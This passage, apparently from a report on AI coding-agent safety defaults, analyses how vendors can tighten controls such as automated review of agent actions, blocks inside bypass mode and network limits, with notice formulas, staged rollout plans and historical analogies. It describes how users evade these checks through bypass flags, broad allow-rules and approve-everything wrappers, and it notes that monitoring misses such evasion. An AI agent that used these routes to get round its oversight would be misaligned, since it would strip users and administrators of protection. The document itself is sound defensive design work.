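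This is a reasonable way to read people's settings, because someone who never touched a setting hasn't expressed a preference, while someone who wrote "start in Manual mode" into a file probably meant it. But the rule also preserves the choices that the vendor would most like to change. A person who starts every session with the bypass flag stays in bypass mode, where automated review would add the most protection, and will probably never see the question if they have no stored default.

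Such users might respond better to evidence about their own work than to a general question. In September, Anthropic added an estimate to Claude Code's usage report of how many recent permission prompts automated review could have handled. Claude Code also lets users in Manual mode switch to automated review from inside a prompt for a shell command, when they are most likely to want fewer prompts. Users in bypass mode see hardly any prompts, so it would be more persuasive to show them how many of their recent actions the reviewer would have blocked. If it would have blocked only two in a month, turning the checks back on would disrupt their work very little.

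A vendor can keep a user's setting and still change what it does. In early June, Anthropic (2026) made Claude Code ask before writing files that can run code, such as shell startup files, even for users who had chosen to accept file edits automatically. Their mode kept its name, so an owner who checks only that the vendor left their settings file untouched would miss the change. The notice therefore has to describe behaviour.

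### How much notice to give

Every week of notice is also a week without the new protection. Let g be the rise in effective protection if nobody opts out, x the share of all sessions that extra notice keeps out of bypass mode, c₁ the new catch rate, and T the number of weeks the vendor looks ahead. Waiting n extra weeks is worthwhile if

n × g < x × c₁ × T

For the tightening from 89% to 95%, with a quarter of sessions already in bypass mode, g is 4.5 percentage points. If extra notice keeps one session in a hundred out of bypass mode for a year, it saves 1 × 0.95 × 52, or about 49 point-weeks, which justifies waiting up to 11 weeks. For replacing prompts with automated review, g is about 57 points, so the same saving justifies waiting only about six days. Anthropic's seven days of notice therefore looks defensible for the change it was making, but would probably be too short before a small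 tightening.

The formula works only if owners use the time, and that depends on what prompts them to return to the problem. Chrome withdrew support for certificates signed with SHA-1, an ageing algorithm, between 2014 and 2017, with warnings introduced in stages. It stopped trusting certificates from the authority Symantec over 2017 and 2018. Because certificates expire, many owners can replace an old one at its normal renewal during a long transition. The owner of a nightly script has no such renewal date and could ignore the script for three years as easily as for three months, so the vendor has to create a reason to look at it.

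Some of the people who need to act won't be ready however early they're told. After Chrome began enforcing its certificate-logging rule in 2018, for example, the sites with the most errors were waiting for their certification authorities to add support, so telling the sites' owners earlier wouldn't have helped much.

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, published on 3 December 2026, set a much shorter deadline. Google intends Chrome to stop trusting certification authorities' keys of a type called P-256 from 15 March 2027, 102 days after publication. If a site's certificate depends on such a key, visitors will then see a full-page warning until the owner installs a certificate from an authority that uses a different kind of key. Owners with 90-day certificates will renew them before the deadline anyway, but this helps only if the authority has changed its own key by then.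 Owners with 200-day certificates may have to replace them early.

Google said it chose this pace because moving to encryption that quantum computers can't break had become more urgent. Simons notes that the announcement came a day after the US government warned of a threat to internet security systems. Simons had asked Google whether the two were connected and how many sites the change would affect. Without a site count, outsiders can't judge whether 102 days is enough.

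A short deadline is more workable in the P-256 plan because Google has already contacted every certification authority with an affected key, and these organisations can fix many sites at once. Owners can also check for themselves whether they need a new certificate. An agent vendor could justify a similar deadline if attackers were exploiting the old default, the fix was ready, and the vendor knew how to reach the people who had to apply it. A general wish to be safer sooner wouldn't justify one, because the formula already includes the protection lost by waiting.

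Changing a default without notice can do the vendor more harm than good. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature*, describes a Claude Code release of 1 July that made the agent carry on without its user if they didn't answer a question within 60 seconds. Anthropic soon made this timeout optional (release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*), but the surprise had already done some damage. Alders's post explains how to turn off automatic updates, and warns that doing so also stops plugin updates. The release had loosened a default, but an unexpected tightening gives users the same reason to stop updating.

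### Making sure the right people hear

Few people will learn of a change by reading a changelog. Anthropic's changelog for 9 November listed more than 20 changes, including a narrower check on account email addresses. Eight weeks after automated review became the default on every plan, Ganglani (2026) wrote in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that almost nobody had noticed. That is one blogger's impression, and Claude Code does show a notice in the first affected session. But people can easily dismiss a single notice when they are trying to do something else.

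Ganglani also told readers that their team's "safety posture quietly loosened", while Anthropic described the change as safer than the prompts it replaced. Either description can be right, depending on how carefully a team had read its prompts. The notice should list both what the agent will now do without asking and what it will now refuse, so that each team can tell which description applies to it.

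A warning in the output of a headless job may reach nobody. Before OpenAI removed Codex's `--full-auto` flag, it made the flag print a deprecation warning. Vaughan says the flag never appeared in the command's help text, but many scripts and build jobs used it because it was the easiest way to run the agent unattended. (Vaughan's posts disagree on whether the removal came in version 0.147.0 or in a preview of 0.152.0.) As long as a job succeeds, its owner has no reason to open the log, so they find out about the change when the flag stops working.

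At that point the owner may use `--yolo`, so the error message should name a replacement that keeps the sandbox. One candidate is `--approve-for-me`, which OpenAI added in version 0.147.0. According to Vaughan, it lets the reviewing model handle approvals without changing the configuration file.

A vendor can also let users undo a single change without affecting other settings. oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026) reports that since 4 December, Claude Code's headless runs have ended with an error code when automated review can't check an action. A scheduler that reads the code will now mark such a run as failed. Owners who can't accept that yet can restore the old behaviour with one environment variable, which affects nothing else. Such variables tend to stay in scripts for as long as they work, so the vendor can announce an end date when it introduces the variable and print that date in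 the job's output during the last few weeks.

### Organisations and their administrators

An administrator can decide for hundreds of people, so the vendor has fewer people to reach, but each refusal affects more users. In Claude Code, an administrator can fix the starting mode for everyone or turn off automated review. Since version 2.1.251, turning it off also affects sessions already running.

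GitHub and OpenAI let administrators block the riskiest settings. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting that stops Copilot CLI and VS Code from skipping permission prompts. It applies to people who have a licence through the company's account, so it may not cover a developer who signs in with a personal account. OpenAI's example policy file for Codex, which lists the sandbox modes employees may use, allows a read-only mode and one that can write to the workspace, but leaves out full access.

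Forbidding bypass mode can do more than any improvement to the reviewer. With a quarter of sessions in bypass mode, even a perfect reviewer would stop only 75% of dangerous actions. If the administrator forbids bypass mode and everyone uses a reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous actions, the organisation stops 89% of them. But if the administrator also turns off automated review, everyone goes back to prompts, where the catch rate may be as low as 13.6%. Tired employees can also write an allow-rule for Python, which restores most of what bypass mode permitted. Automated review sets such rules aside, which is a good reason to pin it as the default before forbidding bypass mode.

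Some organisations will need more time, for example because an auditor has to approve each change to their build system. If they can delay only by pinning the old default, the pin may stay for years, because nothing prompts anyone to remove it. An extension with an end date avoids this. The administrator picks a date within a limit, the vendor records who asked and why, and the new default applies automatically when the extension runs out. Thirty days with one renewal should be enough for most build systems.

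The vendor can be generous in allowing delays to small tightenings. If an organisation that accounts for 2% of all sessions delays a change that would add 4.5 points of protection, overall protection is about 0.1 points lower until it switches. If the same organisation stays on permission prompts when it could have automated review, overall protection is about 1.1 points lower, so the vendor has more reason to ask why it hasn't switched.

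Administrators also need a way to respond before a change takes effect. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 30 November describe a new version of projects, a feature for grouping related work, that starts turning on for eligible Team organisations on 9 December unless an owner selects "Keep disabled". Nine days' notice may be enough for a feature that people can ignore. For a rule that can stop a company's nightly builds, the same option would work better with more notice and a "keep until" date beside it.

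### Pinned versions

An organisation can also avoid a new default by refusing to update. Version 2.1.163 of Claude Code let administrators set a minimum and a maximum version, according to claudekit, which tracks its releases. The maximum holds back an unwanted change, while the minimum stops individual employees from staying on an old release. For example, an administrator could set the minimum to 2.1.257 so that everyone has the default block on requesting a cloud machine's credentials.

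People who pin a version often want fewer surprises and don't object to any particular rule. Since 17 November, Claude Desktop has offered them an alternative to pinning. Its default channel, Stable, gets new versions less often and after more testing, while its Latest channel gets one about once a day. A company on Stable still receives every protection, a little later than companies on Latest.

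If a single release combines a security fix with a stricter default, users have to accept both or neither. A vendor can avoid this by maintaining one older version that receives fixes but keeps the old default. This takes engineering time, and a vendor that releases almost daily can't do it for every version, so it might pick one each quarter. Moving checks to the vendor's servers also helps. Where Anthropic's servers review an agent's actions, the company can presumably improve the reviewing model without waiting for customers to update, though the checks built into an old client don't change.

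The vendor then needs to publish an end date for supporting the older version. On 30 October, Anthropic deprecated a faster mode for one of its older models and scheduled its removal for 30 November, after which requests for it return an error. That is reasonable for a speed option, because the user only has to choose another. Shutting off an old agent version the same way would break every job that runs on it, including jobs the new rule would not have affected. Before ending support, the vendor should contact the organisations that still use the old version. It could set the end date about 12 weeks after the new default has reached everyone else.

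### A 16-week schedule

Suppose the vendor of the nightly dependency updater wants to block network access by default, except to addresses that each owner allows. The change would raise the catch rate from 89% to 95%. By the formula for notice, a delay of up to about 11 weeks for most users is worthwhile if it keeps one session in a hundred out of bypass mode.

| Weeks | Who gets the new rule | Notice | Condition for starting |
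|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Nobody, while the rule runs in log-only mode | Public announcement with the final date | Every known kind of job has run once against the rule |
| 6–7 | The vendor's own jobs, and volunteers | A message to each volunteer | Drafted exceptions clear the most common blocks in the log |
| 8–9 | New interactive users, and a random tenth of existing ones who never chose a setting | A notice in the first session, naming the way back | Volunteers' jobs finish as often as before |
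| 10–11 | Other interactive users who never chose a setting, except a comparison group | The same notice | Fewer than 6.3% of protected sessions in the random tenth have switched to bypass mode because of the rule |
| 12–13 | Headless jobs with no blocks in the log | A line in the morning pull request | The same kinds of job have passed a one-night trial |
| 14–15 | Headless jobs whose owners have approved an exception | Confirmation of what the exception allows and when it ends | The job has finished once with the rule on |
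| 16 | Remaining headless jobs, and organisations without an extension | Reminders eight weeks, four weeks and one week before | The vendor has contacted every owner and administrator it can identify |

Log-only mode lasts five weeks because any five weeks include the end of a month, when billing and reporting jobs run, whereas four weeks could miss it. The vendor also uses the log to see whom to contact. An owner whose job has only reached the package registry needs one line of explanation, while an owner whose job downloads from six addresses needs a drafted exception that lists them. If both received the same long message, the first owner would learn to ignore the vendor's messages.

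The reminders are few for the same reason. A warning at the top of every morning's pull request would appear more than 100 times before week 16, and the owner would stop noticing it long before then.

Some owners will still do nothing until their job fails, so the vendor can make it fail early. On one announced night in week 11, the vendor turns the rule on for all headless jobs except those of organisations that have asked for an extension, then returns to log-only mode the next day. An owner who missed every message finds a failed run in the morning, with the drafted exception attached and five weeks left to approve it. The vendor has to state clearly in the failure message that the job will work again that night. Otherwise some owners will immediately add the bypass flag, which the schedule is meant to prevent.

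Interactive users who have stored another setting keep it, and the vendor asks them once, in week 10, whether they want to switch to the new default. The comparison group of about 1,400 users stays on the old default until week 16. Organisations that asked for an extension move in week 20, or in week 24 if they renewed it. Support for the last version with the old default can end around week 36.

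An attack could start before the rule fully takes effect. If a malicious package began sending stolen keys to a particular address in week 3, the vendor could immediately block that address for everyone and keep the rest of the rule on its original dates. The block would disrupt little, since hardly any legitimate job would need that address. Enforcing the whole rule that night would break thousands of jobs, and waiting until week 16 would leave users exposed.

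## Deciding whether to continue, pause or reverse

A vendor releases a new rule in stages so that it can stop the rollout partway. Before each stage, it has to decide whether to continue, pause at the current stage or switch the rule off.

### What failure looks like after launch

| Sign | How it can mislead | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| More sessions start in bypass mode | New users or an unrelated feature can raise the share too | The comparison group over the same weeks |
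| Exceptions get wider | The logs still show the control as on | How many different commands each rule lets through |
| Installations stay on the last version before the change | Some are just slow to update | Whether they also skip the next few releases |
| Blogs and forums explain how to disable the control | One angry post can travel a long way | Whether they recommend a narrow exception or the bypass flag |
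| Support requests rise | People who ask for help haven't given up on the control yet | Which block caused each request |
| Use falls | Holidays and rival products have the same effect | How many people left each group |

Few support requests can be a bad sign, because users who have found the bypass flag no longer need help. A nightly job also stops failing once its owner adds the flag, so a drop in failures is good news only if the share of runs using the flag hasn't risen.

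The vendor can distinguish a brief spike in bypassing from a lasting shift by following everyone who got the rule in the same week and counting how many switch to bypass mode and how many switch back. It should judge by the share of sessions in bypass mode rather than the number of new switches. If 8% switch in the first week and nobody does afterwards, a chart of new switches will show a brief spike, even though those users may still be unprotected because they put the bypass flag in a script.

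Slow losses are easier to miss. Suppose a rule raises the catch rate from 89% to 95% but causes an extra 1% of the remaining protected sessions to be lost each week. After two weeks the loss is 2%, still below the 6.3% at which the change stops helping, but it passes 6.3% in the seventh week.

### Office macros: a three-week pause

A macro is a small program stored inside an Office document. Attackers emailed documents with macros that installed malware when the recipient clicked "Enable content". In 2022 Microsoft removed that button for files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that users who trust a file now have to open its Properties window and tick "Unblock". This removes the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to downloaded files.

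Microsoft's macro block began to reach a preview group on 12 April 2022. On 6 July a user noticed that the old behaviour had returned and asked about it under Microsoft's announcement. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) reproduces the reply, in which a Microsoft employee confirmed the rollback and apologised that it had started before Microsoft announced it. Microsoft then said the rollback was temporary, announced the restart on 20 July, and began releasing the block to ordinary users again on 27 July. Most large organisations got it between October and January.

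Many complaints came from companies that shared files through cloud services, including Microsoft's own SharePoint and OneDrive. Staff thought of these files as internal, but Office treated them as coming from the internet, as Ducklin explains in *Office macro security* (2022). Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Rescinds Decision To Block Office Macros* reports that other users couldn't find the "Unblock" box, which may not appear for files on a network share, according to Microsoft's page.

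When Microsoft restarted the rollout, its notice described clearer instructions but no change to the rule. The instructions page now lists fixes for each place a file might be stored. Also, if a user had enabled a document's macros before the change, they keep running.

Attackers reacted before most users had the new default. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that the use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while the number of campaigns using Windows shortcuts and container files, such as ZIP-like archives and disk images, rose by nearly 175%. A document inside a container could lack the Mark of the Web, so Office didn't block its macros. Proofpoint sells email security, so it benefits when threats seem to be changing fast, and a few large criminal groups can change its counts considerably.

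MS-ISAC's *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery* found a similar 173% rise in cases and submissions involving container files from 2021 to 2022. MS-ISAC helps US state and local governments with security, and its article invites them to join. Neither source counts successful infections before and after the block, so we can't tell how much harm it prevented. An agent vendor should expect attackers to adapt too, and test its catch rate against new attacks after launch.

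### SameSite cookies: a three-month pause

Websites store small pieces of data called cookies in the browser, for example to keep a user signed in. In 2020 Chrome stopped sending a site's cookies with many requests that start on other sites, unless the site's owner had labelled the cookies for that use and sent them over HTTPS. If the owner did nothing, logins that passed through a second site could stop working.

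Chromium's *SameSite Updates* records that Google began gradually releasing its SameSite cookie changes to ordinary users in the week of 17 February 2020. Google rolled them back on 3 April. Chromium Blog's *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* (2020) explains that, because of the pandemic, Google didn't want to risk breaking sites that provided essential services. Pre-release versions of Chrome kept the new behaviour for half their users so that site owners could continue testing.

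Chromium Blog's *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* (2020) gave site owners 47 days' notice that the rollout would restart. Google resumed it on 14 July, and on 11 August set the target to all users of recent versions. Companies could keep the old behaviour for named sites until at least July 2021. In March 2021, Google announced the removal of the last flags for turning off the new behaviour.

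### The seat-belt interlock: a reversal by law

From August 1973, US regulators required new cars without automatic crash protection to have an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front fastened their seat belts. *Buckling Up* (Transportation Research Board, 2004) found only one earlier government-funded trial. In that trial, rental-car drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and on 49% to 51% with reminders alone, a difference that could have been due to chance. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

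Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, watched traffic in 19 cities and interviewed 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. The share of front-seat occupants in these cars who wore both the lap and shoulder belts fell from 64% in February 1974 to 41% in November. A third of drivers said someone had disabled the interlock, usually by pulling out one plug, and another 13% got around it, for example by buckling the belt behind their back. The interlock was disabled for 30% of people who had owned the car for up to six months and 40% of those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months.

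It was also 43% among people who drove at least 20,000 miles a year, against 28% among those who drove less than 10,000. An agent vendor should check whether its heaviest users are also the most likely to opt out, because each opt-out would then remove more protection than the basic break-even formula assumes.

The interlock often caused problems for drivers who had done nothing wrong. Nineteen per cent reported a malfunction, and 9% said the car wouldn't start even with the belt fastened. About half of those with a malfunction hadn't had it fixed, so repair records would have missed much of the problem. In a test described in The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, a newer interlock on the gearshift initially stopped all 16 drivers who said they always wore a belt, because they tried to put the car in gear before buckling up.

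Congress received angry letters, and the House voted 339 to 49 against the requirement, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. The law is dated 27 October 1974, and the requirement ended two days later, according to a letter from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. Congress also banned the agency from requiring long buzzers. The replacement was a light and sound lasting four to eight seconds. In a later rental-car study, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

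The interlock had worked better than its replacement, even though so many people disabled it. In late 1974, only 5% of people in 1973 cars, which had just a light and buzzer, wore both belts. Some of the gap probably came from the more convenient one-piece belt in the 1974 cars. Automotive Fleet later reported a survey in which 29.2% of people in 1974 cars wore belts, against 21.1% in 1976 cars. Large gains came only after states began to require belt use. The Transportation Research Board puts observed use at 14% in 1984 and 62% in 1992.

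### Why two changes survived and one didn't

| | Office macros | SameSite cookies | Seat-belt interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people fix the cause? | Yes, once they found the right setting | Yes, site owners could label their cookies | Often not, if the belt hurt or the interlock was faulty |
| Were instructions ready? | Not clear enough until July | Yes, months before the first stage | 43% of drivers had received none |
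| What happened to the goal? | Microsoft kept the rule and rewrote the help pages | Google kept the rule and moved the date | Congress replaced the rule with a weak reminder |

Instructions help when people want to comply and don't know how. Microsoft's customers wanted particular files to work, so a clearer page could satisfy them. Belt use didn't differ significantly between drivers who had received instructions and those who hadn't. Comfort seems to have mattered much more, since 72% of drivers who reported no discomfort said they wore both belts, compared with 7% of those who reported the most. The survey exaggerates that gap because it counted disabling the interlock because of discomfort as a sign of discomfort.

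All three cases are reversals, so they can't show how often a vendor does better by continuing. The interlock was also a legal requirement, which gave drivers a reason to write to Congress. An unhappy agent user is more likely to change a setting or leave.

The interlock is still the best example of the danger of changing a safety method too late. Regulators had evidence from the rental-car trial that people resisted the device, but they required it in nearly every new car without a larger test. Anthropic changed its method while it could still win users over, by introducing automated review as a safer alternative to bypass mode for people who wanted to start a long task and walk away.

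### Responses short of reversal

Reversing a stricter rule doesn't restore protection for the users who started bypassing the defaults because of it. Suppose the rule raises protection from 89% to 95% for users who keep the defaults, but the share of users who bypass them rises from 25% to 28%. Effective protection is then 68.4%, up from 66.8%. If the vendor reverses the rule and the new bypass users leave their flags in place, effective protection falls to 0.72 × 89%, or 64.1%, which is lower than before the rule was introduced. Reversal makes sense if the rule is damaging users' work, or if users are switching to the bypass faster than the vendor can fix the cause. Otherwise, a smaller response usually protects more people.

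The first thing to try is fixing the false block that stops the most work. If the rule can't tell harmless commands from harmful ones by their text, the vendor can check their effects instead. Caper, the system from *Shall We Approve?*, runs each command in a copy of the workspace, then keeps the result or rolls it back and tells the agent why. On one benchmark, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six existing systems. This approach suits commands that change local files, but a message to an outside server can't be rolled back, so the vendor would still have to block the connection.

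The vendor can also narrow the rule temporarily. Google did this with SameSite by still sending unlabelled cookies less than two minutes old with certain cross-site form submissions, which kept some logins working. Chromium called the exemption temporary and gave developers a flag that cut the two minutes to ten seconds, so they could quickly test what would break without it.

If only one group is struggling, the vendor can extend that group's deadline. In October 2019, after feedback from companies, Google delayed its test with beta users by one version so that administrators would have controls ready. Everyone else kept the original launch version.

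Two other responses deal with bypass mode directly. The vendor can allow it only on isolated machines, such as disposable containers with no production passwords. Or it can keep a few firm blocks on inside bypass mode. If those blocks stop a share m of dangerous actions there, effective protection becomes

(1 − b)c + bm

With b at 25% and c at 89%, blocks that stop 18% of dangerous actions in bypass mode add 4.5 percentage points to the overall catch rate. Raising the catch rate everywhere else to 95% would add the same amount, provided no more users switched to bypass mode. Like any firm block, these must almost never stop legitimate work. Good candidates for blocking are deleting a home directory and sending a secret key to an unknown server.

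### Whether to remove bypass mode

Removing bypass mode seems likely to make users safer overall, because the people who use it have almost no protection to lose. Suppose 25 of every 100 sessions run in bypass mode, and 10 of those would accept automated review if the mode were removed. The other 15 would move to an unprotected tool, where they would be about as safe as before. Users as a whole would be safer if fewer than 10 of the 75 protected sessions also moved to an unprotected tool.

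Bypassing the checks may also be unfair to customers or colleagues, because the developer may be putting their records or work at risk without their consent.

Users can reasonably object that the machine is theirs. They could type any of the agent's commands themselves, and the reviewing model is sometimes wrong. If the vendor provides no override, users can't let the agent run a command that the model has wrongly blocked, even on their own computers.

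It is unclear how many users feel strongly about control. In the interlock survey, 46% of drivers had disabled or tricked the system, but only 5% of all drivers gave opposition on principle as a reason. Inconvenience and discomfort were each cited more than twice as often. Most bypass users may likewise just want fewer interruptions, which a vendor can offer without removing anything.

The arithmetic also leaves out people who use both modes. Someone who bypasses the checks for only one job a week may move every session to another tool, including those they now run with the checks on. Others may stay but write a wrapper that approves everything, so the vendor can't see the risk in its logs. When the reviewer improves, the vendor has no easy way to win back the users who left.

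A vendor can make bypass mode harder to enter by accident without removing it. According to Claude Code Digest, Anthropic took the mode out of the default keyboard cycle in March 2026, so users have to enable it with a flag when they start the agent. For individuals, it seems best to keep the mode behind a flag, with the few firm blocks still on. On company machines, where the employer owns the data and is responsible for any harm, administrators have a good case for forbidding the mode outside isolated environments. A vendor that still wants to remove it for everyone should first test the removal on a random group of users, as with any other stricter default.

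### A worked decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. The vendor of the nightly dependency updater has 40,000 users and wants to restrict network access. It applies the new rule to 2,000 random users (5%) and keeps another random 2,000 on the old default. Nobody leaves the product. After four weeks, the vendor samples one session per user.

| Invented result | Comparison group | Trial group |
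|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on the same 1,000 planted actions | 89% | 95% |
| Share of sessions in bypass mode | 25.0% | 28.0% |
| Scheduled runs that failed | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Effective protection | 66.8% | 68.4% |

The rule passes the break-even test because 28.0% is below the limit of 29.7%. The higher catch rate adds 4.3 points of protection and the extra bypassing removes 2.7, for a net gain of about 1.6 points.

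But another random sample could have given a different answer. With n users in each group, the standard error of the gain is

√(c₀²b₀(1 − b₀)/n + c₁²b₁(1 − b₁)/n) ≈ 1.3 points

The 95% range is about twice that on either side, from −0.9 to +4.2 points, and would be slightly wider if it included the uncertainty in the catch rates. So the vendor can't rule out that the change has made users less safe. If the shares stayed the same, the vendor would need about 4,700 users in each group to bring the bottom of the range up to zero.

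Before the trial, the vendor decided to analyze users who run scheduled jobs separately from other users. Choosing the split in advance matters because a vendor that tries enough splits afterwards will find a bad result by chance. The catch rates are the same for both groups.

| Invented result | Interactive users (1,600 per group) | Job owners (400 per group) |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass share with the old default | 24.0% | 29.0% |
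| Bypass share with the new rule | 24.5% | 42.0% |
| Break-even bypass share | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Change in effective protection | +4.1 points | −8.1 points |
| 95% range | +1.4 to +6.8 | −14.2 to −2.0 |

The rule clearly helps interactive users and harms job owners. The trial group's jobs ran 11,200 times and failed 560 times. Of those failures, 240 happened because the vendor's draft exceptions included the address where the package registry lists its packages but not the one it serves the files from. Adding the second address would cut the failure rate from 5.0% to about 2.9%.

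The vendor therefore continues the rollout for interactive users and pauses it for jobs that don't have the rule yet. It keeps the rule on for the 400 job owners in the trial, because switching it off wouldn't remove their bypass flags and would lower their protection from 55% to 52%. It corrects their exceptions, then writes to everyone who switched to bypass mode during the trial with the corrected exception and the one line to delete from their script.

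The vendor then runs a second trial on job owners who have never seen the rule, since the first group's flags would distort the result. Suppose each group has 2,000 owners and 29% of the comparison group is in bypass mode. If 30.5% of the trial group is in bypass mode, that would put the gain between 0.2 and 5.4 points, and the vendor could go ahead. If the trial group's share is still above 33.5%, the vendor should narrow the rule for scheduled jobs before trying again.
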